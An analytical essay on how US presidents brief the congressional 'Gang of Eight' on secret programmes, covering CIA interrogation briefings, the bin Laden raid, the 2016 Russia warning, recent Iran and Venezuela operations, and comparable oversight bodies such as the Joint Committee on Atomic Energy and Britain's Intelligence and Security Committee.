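In May 2009 Pelosi, by then Speaker, said the CIA had told her in September 2002 that it was not using waterboarding. A list of briefings the agency compiled in May 2009 suggested that it had instead described techniques already used on Abu Zubaydah. There was no recording or agreed minutes to settle the matter.

The CIA's account of that briefing was one paragraph long. An internal email reported that people at the meeting had "questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them", but the CIA deleted this point from its first record, according to Adler and colleagues, who rely on the Senate study. The agency then wrote up its briefing of Graham and Shelby in nearly the same words as the altered version, although different people had attended.

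The email shows that someone questioned the legality of the techniques and that the CIA's official record left this out. It does not prove Pelosi right, because it does not show who raised the question (it could have been Goss, Pelosi or an aide) or whether the briefers admitted that waterboarding had begun.

The 2009 list had other faults. It listed Christopher Mellon as attending a July 2004 briefing, although he had already left his job as the Senate committee's Democratic staff director. Adler and colleagues also doubt whether a briefing planned for September 4, 2003 took place. A later CIA memorandum describes it, and preparatory papers survive, but no record from the time confirms it and neither staff director remembered it.

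Notes taken by Congress proved more useful. Rockefeller took seven pages of handwritten notes at the March 2005 briefing. When the CIA's cables became available years later, his aides compared them with his notes and found inaccuracies and omissions in what the agency had told him about the techniques and their effectiveness.

The cables were also incomplete. At least one account of Abu Zubaydah's waterboarding survived only in emails, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report*. Yet Hayden had assured the committee in 2007 that the cables were a "more than adequate representation" of the destroyed tapes.

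The 2010 law requires a record of who received a briefing, but such a record would not have resolved Pelosi's dispute with the CIA. Both sides agreed that she attended a briefing and disagreed about what the CIA said there. A short written summary, with copies for the agency and the committee, would have been better evidence.

### Would the full committees have acted sooner?

Critics of restricted briefings believe that these programmes lasted as long as they did because so few legislators knew about them. The best evidence comes from the Justice Department, where one lawyer working alone wrote a flawed opinion that stood for about two years. His successors found the flaws within months. The Intelligence Community Inspectors General concluded that strict limits on access had kept the department from reviewing the programme properly at the start. Some of the committees' own lawyers would probably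 also have noticed that the opinion left out a section of the 1978 law, if they had seen it.

Graham's unanswered questions support the same conclusion. He chaired the committee in September 2002, when Democrats controlled the Senate, and wanted to know more about interrogation. The CIA avoided answering by waiting about three months for him to leave. Shelby gave up the vice chairmanship at the same time, so neither senator briefed in 2002 was still leading the committee in 2003. If all the members had known, some of those who stayed could have kept asking. Waterboarding had already begun, but the CIA did not capture Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, until March 2003, and it used the harsh techniques on him soon afterwards.

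Even limited access could correct an error. In February 2005 Goss testified that the CIA had carried out about eight of its inspector general's ten recommendations on detainees, but the inspector general's office counted five. Because of the mistake, the whole committee gained access to the recommendations, though not to the rest of the report, and that September it publicly pressed the agency to carry out the remaining ones.

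But Congress also often deferred to the White House. In 2004 House and Senate negotiators dropped a ban on cruel treatment by intelligence officers after the White House objected. Harman, one of the negotiators, said the question was too complex for that bill. In 2005 the Senate committee's majority refused to investigate, even though the public had seen photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Republicans controlled both chambers from 2003 to 2006, and many were probably reluctant to confront a Republican president over terrorism.

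Some Republicans challenged the administration once they knew more. In May 2006 two Republicans on the Senate intelligence committee joined the Democrats in voting, 9 to 6, to demand a report on secret prisons. In June Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that the administration's position on surveillance denigrated the authority of Congress (Senate Committee on the Judiciary, 2006). It is hard to credit better briefings for this, because newspapers had already described both programmes and public opinion may have mattered more.

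The bulk collection of phone records is a better test, because for several years the whole Senate committee knew about it and the public did not. It began under Bush's 2001 order and later continued under the surveillance court. The committee held closed hearings on it in 2009, and in 2010 and 2011 its leaders invited every senator to read a classified description. The Senate renewed the law behind it in May 2011 by 72 votes to 23, and Ron Wyden and Mark Udall were the only committee members to vote against renewal. At a closed hearing that June, most members strongly supported the programme. In January 2014, seven months after Snowden's leaks made the programme public, Obama announced that he would end it in its existing form.

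A fully informed committee can therefore approve a programme that the public later rejects. A committee can also receive inaccurate information even when every member is briefed. In views published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Rockefeller wrote that access for all members had made hearings on interrogation possible, but that "the challenge of getting accurate information from the CIA persisted".

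The critics' claim that wider access would have exposed legal and factual mistakes earlier is well supported. They have much less evidence that the committees would have stopped either programme. Before 2005 a majority of members would probably have supported the surveillance, perhaps after asking for a change in the law. The interrogation programme is harder to judge, because the CIA gave a misleading account even to the few legislators it briefed. Timing mattered a great deal there, because the CIA had finished interrogating most of the 39 prisoners by early 2005, and no one was left in the programme when the full committee heard about the techniques.

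### What silence in a briefing proves

Defenders of the administration answer that leaders of both parties knew and did not object. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody had suggested stopping the programme in any of the surveillance briefings. Cheney made a similar claim on television and dismissed Rockefeller's protest as "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning one Rockefeller wrote to protect himself, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*. Roberts was harsher, saying in a statement quoted by The Washington Times that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools".

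They have a point. Rockefeller's letter went unanswered, yet Adler and colleagues describe no second written protest from him about the surveillance before the press disclosed it more than two years later. Notes from the July 2004 briefing on interrogation show that he and Roberts generally supported the CIA's efforts but questioned whether the techniques worked. In March 2003, when CNN asked whether Khalid Sheikh Mohammed might be sent to a country that allowed torture, Rockefeller said he "wouldn't take anything off the table". His aides reply that he had also said American interrogators would be "proper" with the prisoner.

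Hayden's statement and the letter are compatible, since Rockefeller wrote that he could not judge the programme but did not ask the agency to stop. A leader may also keep quiet because the briefing is hard to follow, protest seems pointless, or the briefers have left out the worst part. The slides the CIA prepared for September 2003 contained false information about how professional, humane and effective the interrogations were, so a senator could have accepted that description without accepting what the CIA actually did.

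The briefers' recollection that members did not object is also weak evidence. Bush said the members had been free to express approval or disapproval, but Rockefeller and Pelosi said they had raised concerns and had not been given a chance to approve or disapprove, according to Cumming. Other members could not recall any objections. The CIA removed a question about legality from its account of the 2002 briefing, so a reader of the official record would have concluded that nobody had asked one.

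A leader who attends a briefing and does nothing can fairly be asked why, and cannot later claim to have known nothing. But the leader's inaction does not make a programme lawful or show that Congress agreed to it.

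## Operations and warnings briefed to the eight since 2011

Since 2011, Presidents have briefed the Gang of Eight on commando raids and on warnings that a foreign power is attacking the country. Unlike the surveillance and interrogation programmes, which ran for years, a raid is over in a night, and the President can then make it public. A warning is harder to handle in secret because people outside the group usually have to act on it. The two cases with the fullest public record are the raid that killed Osama bin Laden and the 2016 warning about Russian interference in the presidential election, and they turned out very differently.

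### The bin Laden raid

In August 2010, US intelligence traced one of bin Laden's couriers to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama learned of the compound in September, chaired at least five National Security Council meetings on it the following spring, and ordered the raid on April 29, 2011, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (2011). The raid took place on May 1, Washington time, and the team was at the compound for less than 40 minutes.

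Some congressional leaders had known about Osama bin Laden's compound for months. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, had known of it since December. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, took over the House committee in January and was "kept in the loop from day one", according to a senior official quoted in Fox News' *Top Lawmakers Kept in the Loop on UBL from Day One*. Officials also briefed his committee's staff director. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, had been "in the know for some time". Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and was not one of the eight, also had a briefing, but it is unclear when.

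There is less evidence about the other five leaders. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported fifteen years after the raid that Obama had briefed the Gang of Eight beforehand. Soon after bin Laden's death, Rogers said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation with Mike Rogers* that Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, had engaged "at the chairman or the big-eight level all through the process". That could mean Panetta engaged all eight throughout, or the two chairs for most of it and the others near the end.

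Nothing is known to have leaked from any of them. Rogers belonged to the party opposing Obama and had little to gain politically from the raid's success, yet he and an aide kept the secret for about four months. The administration told them about the plan before it told its own Attorney General, Eric Holder. Four government lawyers wrote the legal opinions on secure laptops and sent drafts by courier, and nobody consulted Holder until just before the raid, according to ABA Journal's *Book*, an article about the journalist Charlie Savage's reporting.

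The White House said that "only a very small group of people" in the government had known about the raid beforehand. But a press account quoted by emptywheel (2011) attributed the choice of date largely to fear of a leak, because too many American officials had heard the plan. Both may be right, since a group that is very small by government standards can still be large enough to make the planners worry about leaks.

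The leaks came after the raid, and within two weeks the press had details of the stealth helicopters, a CIA safe house and the computer drives taken from the compound. Some people in Washington blamed the White House and others suspected Congress, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2011). An inspector general's report attributed one later disclosure to Panetta, stating that he had exposed highly classified information about the raid to a producer of the film *Zero Dark Thirty* at a CIA event that June, according to POGO's *Intelligence Official Cited for “Unauthorized Disclosure” to Congress*.

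Military special forces carried out the raid, but Panetta told PBS that it was "a covert operation" under Title 50, the part of the U.S. Code that contains the covert action statute. The duty to notify Congress therefore applied. The arrangement also worked much as the 1980 sponsors had hoped. A few experienced legislators heard about the raid early enough to object, and Rogers recalled that Panetta worked with them when the agency needed to move resources.

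### Iran and Venezuela

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On January 3, 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on February 28 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The government acknowledged all three military operations almost at once, so the covert action statute gave the eight leaders no right to hear about them, though secret CIA work in support of them might still have needed a presidential finding. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 does apply, and it requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, but it predates the Gang of Eight and does not mention it.

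| Operation | Type | What leaders heard beforehand | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Laden raid, May 2011 | Covert action | At least three of the eight knew, two of them for months | Public announcement the same night |
| Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Military | Nothing as a group, according to The National | Dispute over who had been told |
| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | Military, described by officials as law enforcement | Nothing | Calls to some leaders once it had begun; briefing for the eight on January 5 |
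| War with Iran, February 2026 | Military | A briefing four days earlier, then calls to seven of the eight the night before | Notice to the armed services committees after the strikes began |

The June 2025 entry is the least certain. The National reported that the group received no notice, but one or two leaders may still have received a call. Democrats complained at the time that the administration had left out some members, which would also fit with only part of the group being told.

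The Maduro case is clearer because officials explained themselves in public. President Trump said at his press conference that morning that "Congress has a tendency to leak," Newsday reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead said that the operation depended on several conditions being right on the same night, so he could not call legislators to say it might happen at some point in the next 15 days. He also called the operation "largely a law-enforcement function". The White House did brief some leaders once the operation was under way, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

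Later that month, in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, Rubio (2026) described the raid as "a surgical operation facilitated by our military against two indicted fugitives", Maduro and his wife. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026) stated more bluntly that the military had launched strikes across Venezuela that culminated in the arrests.

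Members of both parties objected. Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, wrote that Congress "should have been informed about the operation earlier", The Daily Signal reported. At the January 28 hearing, Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, pointed out that the military had rehearsed the raid for months, so there had been plenty of time to tell somebody. Rubio answered that rehearsals are partly meant to show whether an operation is possible, and he again mentioned the risk of leaks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*.

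Rubio's point about timing is a good reason not to give legislators a date, but a weaker reason not to tell them about the plan. Feinstein learned of the Abbottabad compound months before Obama decided on a raid, so she needed no long explanation when he did. Trump's point about leaks is somewhat persuasive for Congress as a whole, but he gave no example of a leak by the eight, and the one comparable raid on record is evidence against his point.

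The leaders also complained that an earlier classified briefing had misled them. In that briefing, Rubio told legislators that the United States lacked the legal authority to invade Venezuela and remove Maduro, and that doing so would be very risky, two attendees told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the raid, he said that he and other officials had planned it for months. Leading Democrats accused him of deliberately deceiving them. Officials can plan an operation without having decided to carry it out, so his earlier statement may have been literally true, but a leader who believed it had no reason to ask about a raid.

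Eight weeks later the administration handled Iran differently. On February 24, while Trump was considering an attack, Rubio and CIA director John Ratcliffe briefed the Gang of Eight for about an hour. Afterward Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, called the matter "serious" and said the administration had to justify itself to the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer says Trump administration must ‘make its case’ after Rubio briefing* (2026). On the night of February 27 Rubio called all eight to tell them the strikes were coming, and reached seven. *The Washington Post* identified the one he missed as Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026).

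Within two months of saying that Congress leaks, the administration gave seven congressional leaders several hours' warning of a war. The criticism in January may have changed the administration's mind. It may also have had less to keep secret, since military experts were already saying publicly that American forces were ready to strike.

A call on the night of an attack spares leaders from being surprised by the news, but it comes too late for them to give advice. Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chair, got his call and still complained that Trump had gone ahead "without seeking congressional authorization", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Himes called the conflict "a war of choice with no strategic endgame". Both men wanted a public decision by Congress rather than a better secret briefing, and notifying eight people does not replace that decision.

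### The 2016 warning about Russia

The third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* gives the fullest account of a restricted briefing used as a warning. "Active measures" is a Russian term for covert political influence, including the release of stolen documents.

In June 2016 *The Washington Post* revealed that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers. Most senior officials learned of it from the newspaper and took it for ordinary spying. They changed their minds in late July, when CIA director John Brennan told the White House about intelligence so sensitive that he would deliver it only orally. National security adviser Susan Rice wanted Obama to hear it within an hour or two. The intelligence is redacted in the published report.

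The White House then kept the matter to a handful of people. The secretaries of state, defence and the treasury did not attend the meetings until early September. The National Security Council's senior director for Russia and the White House cybersecurity coordinator did not see the intelligence until after the election. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, and Samantha Power, the ambassador to the United Nations, said the meetings reminded them of those before the bin Laden raid.

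The resemblance was part of the problem. A few commanders and one military team could carry out the raid, but to protect the election, the administration needed help from officials in 50 states, who run the voting and had no access to the intelligence.

Brennan recommended telling the Gang of Eight and thought it important "that this be a personal briefing". He briefed House minority leader Nancy Pelosi on August 11; Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, on August 17; and Reid, by then Senate minority leader, on August 25. On September 6 he separately briefed Feinstein, by then vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, and the four Republicans: Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell, Speaker Paul Ryan, and the intelligence committee chairs, Richard Burr and Devin Nunes.

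Officials normally brief the eight together. The committee noted that Congress was in recess in August, so a group meeting in a secure room would have had to wait until September. That is a reasonable excuse, but three Democrats knew for at least 12 days, and Pelosi for 26, before any Republican did. This is unlikely to have reassured Republicans who already suspected a Democratic administration of using intelligence for the campaign.

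Separate meetings also left doubt about whether everyone had heard the same thing. *The New York Times* reported that Brennan had given Reid an unusual private briefing, and emptywheel (2017) argued that a CIA director should never meet just one of the eight. The committee's dates show that private meetings were the rule that summer, but not what Brennan told each person. Brennan testified in 2017 that the briefings were consistent with the intelligence agencies' later public judgment, including that Russia wanted to help Donald Trump win. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote in his minority views that this was hard to confirm without a transcript.

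### The failed request for a joint statement

On August 15 Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, held a conference call with election officials from all 50 states. He suggested designating election systems as critical infrastructure, which would bring federal help with security. Several officials saw this as a federal takeover, and he shelved the idea. The White House decided that a statement from the leaders of both parties in Congress might persuade states to accept the help voluntarily.

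On September 8, Johnson, FBI director James Comey and White House homeland security adviser Lisa Monaco put the request to the Gang of Eight and the senior members of the two homeland security committees. They left out the most sensitive intelligence, which only the eight had heard. Comey described specific Russian activity, and Johnson explained what his department could do for the states.

Some of those present resisted naming Russia. Monaco recalled McConnell warning that "security people should be careful that you're not getting used", which she took to mean that somebody was exaggerating the intelligence for partisan ends. Burr remembered McConnell asking whether a public letter from congressional leaders would feed the doubts Russia wanted to create about the election. McConnell may well have said both. Nobody transcribed the meeting, and the committee interviewed Monaco almost a year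 later.

Rice and Denis McDonough, the White House chief of staff, shared the second concern. Each told the committee that they had worried about "doing the Russians' dirty work for them" by alarming voters. Officials within the administration also disagreed over whether a warning would do more good than harm.

Obama tried next. In the second week of September he met the House and Senate leaders at the White House, officially to discuss the budget and his trip to China. According to Rice, the main purpose was to ask them for a joint statement on Russia.

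On September 22, without waiting any longer for the others, Feinstein and Schiff announced they had concluded that Russian intelligence agencies were "making a serious and concerted effort to influence the U.S. election". It was the first time anyone in the government had publicly blamed Russia. The Republican chairs of their committees did not sign the statement.

On September 28 the four party leaders sent their joint letter to the head of the National Association of State Election Directors. They warned of "malefactors" who might use cyberattacks to disrupt voting and encouraged states to accept the help offered to them. They did not mention Russia. They also promised to oppose any federal control of elections through the critical infrastructure designation, the option Johnson had already put aside.

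The letter may have done some good. Twenty-one states had contacted Johnson's department for help by October 1, and 33 states and 11 county or local agencies had done so by October 10. But other things happened in those weeks, so nobody can say how much of the increase the letter caused. It also came late, since scanning and repairing a state's systems took at least three weeks and the election was 29 days away on October 10.

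The administration made its own statement on October 7. Clapper and Johnson announced that the intelligence agencies were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the theft of emails from American political organisations, but said they could not yet attribute the probing of state election systems to Russia's government. Comey supported the statement but thought it too late for the FBI to sign. *The Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* recording of Trump about half an hour after the statement's release, and WikiLeaks began publishing the emails of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman roughly half an hour after that. The warning got far less attention than Johnson had expected.

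On January 6, 2017, two months after the election, the agencies published their judgment that Russia had tried to help Trump. If Brennan's testimony is right, the eight had heard the substance of it between two and three months before the election.

### Why the eight could not turn the warning into action

The administration wanted a bipartisan statement because Obama was campaigning for Clinton almost daily and a warning from him alone would look like electioneering. That gave Republican leaders a practical veto that no statute provides. They could refuse to sign, sign a statement that would damage their own candidate weeks before a close election, or agree to one too mild to damage anyone. They took the last option with the September 28 letter. The outcome might have been similar with the parties reversed, because the Gang of Eight includes party leaders, whose job is to win elections.

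Secrecy made agreement harder. Leaders could not show the intelligence to a trusted committee analyst to check whether the CIA was exaggerating, or to colleagues, governors or reporters to persuade them. Feinstein and Schiff could publish their conclusion but not the evidence, so a reader who distrusted Democrats had no reason to believe them. These limits had not mattered during the bin Laden operation, when the leaders only had to keep quiet and tell Panetta if they disapproved.

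Avril Haines, the deputy national security adviser, said that after the difficulty of getting the letter "we tempered our response options". The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the decisions to limit and delay information were "understandable" but had inadvertently constrained the administration's ability to respond. It recommended sharing credible information about a foreign influence campaign as broadly as appropriate, including with Congress, and telling the public as soon as possible, even if the information was incomplete.

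Wyden went further, arguing that the full intelligence committees should have heard everything, with their staff present, so that members could submit written questions and press for declassification. Like Harman in 2006, he pointed out that the eight-leader rule did not cover intelligence collection. The whole Senate committee heard the intelligence shortly after the election. Several members then asked for its release, and much of it was public by January. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, thought a wider briefing could have built the bipartisan support the administration lacked.

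That is plausible, though the evidence from after the election is weaker than it looks, because calling for disclosure in November could no longer change the result. In September the committees' Republicans would have faced the same pressure as McConnell, and a leak would have been more likely with more people briefed. The better argument for briefing the committees is that the two parties' top leaders would not have had to agree. It might have been enough for one or two Republicans respected on security matters to say publicly that the intelligence was sound.

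In their additional views, five Republicans on the Senate committee, including James Risch and Marco Rubio, called the administration's response "inept" and said that its constraints did not prevent a strong one. They also have a point, because Obama could name Russia or impose sanctions without anyone's signature, and he eventually did name it without a joint statement. The restricted briefings explain why Congress did not help him in September, but they do not fully explain why he waited for that help.

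### The 2026 whistleblower complaint

A more recent warning came from inside the government. In February 2026, the eight leaders had to read and return a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. Reports that it went only to the eight and some of their staff are essentially correct. Gabbard described the delivery to the eight, and the letter that Warner and Himes sent her, published in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), gives February 2 as the date the inspector general made the complaint available.

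Besides the allegation about the restricted intelligence report, the employee alleged that the general counsel's office at an agency had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, according to the employee's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026). Tamara Johnson, then the inspector general, could not assess whether this second allegation was credible, the Associated Press reported.

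The complaint could not go to Congress until Gabbard gave instructions for handling it securely. About eight months after the employee had asked for it to be sent, the instructions reached the inspector general on February 2, the same day that *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence, according to The Daily Beast. Warner said the law allowed 21 days and called the delay "an effort to try to bury" the complaint, PBS reported. Gabbard called the accusation "a blatant lie". She said she had never possessed the complaint and had first seen it two weeks before, when she reviewed it to provide the instructions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She had also told the inspector general that her acting general counsel never informed her that the instructions were still needed. Christopher Fox, Johnson's successor, would not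 have classed the complaint as urgent but respected Johnson's decision to do so, Newsday reported.

The officials apparently chose the narrow audience. The provision Warner and Himes quoted in their letter entitles a whistleblower to directions for contacting "the congressional intelligence committees", which have dozens of members. The employee had still not received those directions as of February 24.

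After reading the complaint, the Republican leaders rejected it, and the Democratic leaders wanted to know why it had taken so long. Neither side could settle the matter, because the copy was heavily redacted and the underlying intelligence report was missing. Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted version "due to the assertion of executive privilege", a President's claim to keep certain communications confidential. Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether Trump had made the claim himself. Although both belonged to the Gang of Eight, they could not tell whether press reports that the intelligence concerned discussions about Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, were true.

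## Other ways of giving legislators secret information

The eight leaders who read the whistleblower complaint about Tulsi Gabbard could not check its central claim, because nobody had given them the intelligence report it concerned. Some other small groups of legislators have been better equipped. From 1946 to 1977, a joint committee of Congress oversaw nuclear weapons and nuclear power with its own experts and vaults and a legal right to be informed. Britain and Germany each have a small parliamentary body that sees secret material. But for the Pentagon's most secret programmes, US law provides for a group about as small as the Gang of Eight and attaches fewer conditions.

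### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress was almost unaware that it was funding the first atomic bomb. Officials hid the funding requests in the budgets of several agencies, and four committee chairmen passed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress wanted a more formal arrangement after the war, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear energy under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the joint committee to oversee it.

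The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in each chamber's group. The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore appointed them, without the President's involvement. These leaders usually chose senior members, including some from the armed services and foreign relations committees, and members could serve for as long as their chamber kept them on. Secrecy was one reason for keeping the committee small. In a 1945 debate on its temporary predecessor, Senator Arthur Vandenberg argued that the executive branch and the military would more readily trust a small group with atomic secrets.

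The Commission had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to supply atomic information on request. The committee insisted on hearing about pending decisions. Some, such as sharing atomic data with another country, had to be before the committee for 30 days before they could take effect. A new committee could still receive this kind of advance notice, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot block executive decisions just by passing a resolution of its own.

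The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a staff averaging about 20 people, when the law allowed most committees ten. The staff covered military, civilian and legal questions, visited laboratories, and checked agencies' reports firsthand. Senior members of both parties from both chambers approved each professional appointment. The FBI investigated the staff, and an armed guard protected their offices, which had vaults and soundproofing, according to a pamphlet by the committee (1974). The early CIA subcommittees, by contrast, had to return their papers.

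The committee kept its own classified files and could classify what it wrote. It did not declassify the Commission's secrets on its own authority, and members often sent their speeches to the Commission for checking. But it published a great deal, and by the early 1970s it held most of its hearings in public.

### The criticism that it grew too close

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was powerful because it had access to secret information, and it guarded that access from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri joined it in 1971 because the military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the United States kept atomic weapons overseas. He had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had.

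Symington was then "shocked" by how closely the committee worked with the Commission and the Pentagon. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, had complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

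Despite this criticism, the committee did challenge the Commission, and fought its chairman, Lewis Strauss, for years in the 1950s, partly because he withheld information. But the committee also wanted to speed up civilian nuclear power, and its members broadly agreed that the technology should grow. Outside groups pressed concerns about reactor safety, which some members began to share only around 1970. Expert staff could tell the committee whether a reactor programme was on schedule, but they were less likely to ask whether the country should have one, because the members who employed them had already decided that it should.

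The rest of Congress was badly placed to ask either. Few members knew much about the subject, and when the committee was united, both chambers almost always followed it. In 1974 Congress passed a bill, sponsored by Symington, that required the committee's members to report to both chambers every year. According to *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a White House file prepared for President Ford, the reports would use unclassified material as far as possible.

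Congress abolished the committee in August 1977 and divided its work among other committees. A provision of the U.S. Code from that year preserved the duty to keep the successor committees "fully and currently" informed. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested a joint intelligence committee on the same model, but Congress didn't create one. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the original could be copied, partly because so many members of Congress already knew and cared about terrorism that they would be unlikely to defer to eighteen colleagues.

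### A television appearance and a train journey

Two of the committee's security failures are well documented, both from its first seven years. On November 1, 1949, while officials and scientists were secretly debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a committee member, argued on television that atomic secrecy was not too strict. He complained that scientists wanted to tell everything they knew, then said that scientists were trying to make a "superbomb" with a thousand times the effect of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

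Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, judges from the transcript that Johnson was rambling to win an argument and had not planned a leak. *The Washington Post* put the story on its front page on November 18, and President Truman demanded that the committee stop its leaks. Truman later told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that public excitement had left him no real alternative to going ahead with the bomb. The leak probably narrowed his choices, but it also gave the public its first chance to discuss a weapon that the Commission's scientific advisers had warned could become an instrument of genocide.

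The second failure began with the committee's staff. William Borden, the chief of staff, believed that J. Robert Oppenheimer and others had held back development of the hydrogen bomb. To prove it, his team compiled a 91-page Top Secret history that brought together information officials normally kept apart. In January 1953 the staff sent a six-page extract to the physicist John Wheeler for checking. The extract was perhaps the most important technical part of the history, but it was marked only Secret, so it could go by registered mail instead of with an armed guard.

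Wheeler took the extract on an overnight train to Washington and lost it, according to *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019), which draws on the FBI's file. Borden lost his job over the breach (Physics Today, *PT archives revisited*).

Johnson didn't need staff to say what he said, but the loss on the train resulted from giving a committee expert staff, or at least from what this staff chose to do. They were gathering evidence for a political fight, and they needed an outside physicist because they couldn't handle the technical history themselves. A staff with more scientists might have had less reason to mail the secret.

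### Waived special access programmes

A special access programme, which might be the development of a secret aircraft, is a classified programme that limits who may know about it more tightly than its classification alone would. Under section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense reports on these programmes each year to the "defense committees". According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119*, a summary of the law, these are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and their defence subcommittees. A new programme may not start until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it.

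The Secretary may leave information out of a report after determining that including it would harm national security, and officials then call the programme "waived". The Secretary must still give the missing information, and the reasons for the waiver, to the chair and ranking member of each defence committee. That means eight people if only the four full committees count, but it could be as many as twelve if the appropriations subcommittees count separately. They get this access automatically with their positions.

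The Secretary must decide on each waiver separately, so he or she cannot lawfully issue a blanket waiver for every sensitive programme. The waiver clause has no equivalent of the 180-day rule for covert action. But the main report is due every March, so the Secretary presumably has to decide again each year whether to leave the information out.

The clause does not mention staff, note-taking or publication, so a senator could be asked to judge an unfamiliar weapon with no legal right to bring an engineer. It also does not require anyone to tell the other committee members that a waiver exists, whereas the President must tell other committee members when limiting notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight.

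The U.S. Code has a matching rule for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. That rule also lets the agency's head waive the 30-day wait. The Pentagon's waiver clause covers only the contents of reports, so on a strict reading all members of the defence committees should still learn that a new waived programme is about to begin, though outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Another section of the U.S. Code applies the narrow form of notice to programmes under what the Pentagon calls alternative compensatory control measures, a less elaborate set of restrictions.

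These leaders can threaten to cut a weapons programme's budget more credibly than most of the Gang of Eight can, because they run the committees that authorise and fund the armed forces, and such a programme usually needs money for many years. They would still need the votes of colleagues who do not know what the money is for.

No leak from a briefing on a waived programme is publicly known, but this is poor evidence that the briefings are secure. The government may not admit that a programme exists, so a reader might have no way to recognise a leaked detail as a leak.

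### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament dates from 1994, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 strengthened it. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses, oversee MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence), GCHQ (signals intelligence), and intelligence units in three government departments. The Prime Minister nominates the members after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House then votes on its own nominees.

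The members elect their chair. In July 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, the candidate Boris Johnson's government wanted, and the Conservative Party promptly expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group for several months. Lewis kept the chair, so a Prime Minister who controls nominations does not necessarily control the committee.

Nominations can still cause delay. The Intelligence and Security Committee dissolves with Parliament before an election, and in both 2019 and 2024 more than six months passed before a new one was appointed, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025).

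Members of the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee regularly see highly classified material and question ministers and the heads of the agencies. Disclosing this material without authority is a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989, with a maximum sentence of two years, which the committee considers too short for the worst cases. Members normally examine an operation only after it has ended. They can discover that an agency behaved badly, but they seldom get the chance to object beforehand, which the Gang of Eight is meant to have.

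The committee writes a full classified report and then negotiates with the agencies over what to publish. The agencies ask for deletions and must explain the harm that publication would do. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. Whatever the committee decides, it may not publish anything the Prime Minister considers harmful to the agencies' work. Asterisks in the public version mark each deletion.

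This procedure has produced long, critical public reports, including one in 2023 that called the resources devoted to the threat from China "completely inadequate". It can also be slow. The committee waited more than two years to publish its report on the agencies' foreign partnerships, and blamed the government for much of the delay.

### The dispute over the committee's staff

The committee's staff work for its members but are employed by the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. This became a problem in 2013, when the committee began to oversee two units inside the Cabinet Office. Both sides agreed that the staff should move out, and the Cabinet Office promised safeguards until they could. The committee later wrote that officials had "completely ignored" these promises in recent years.

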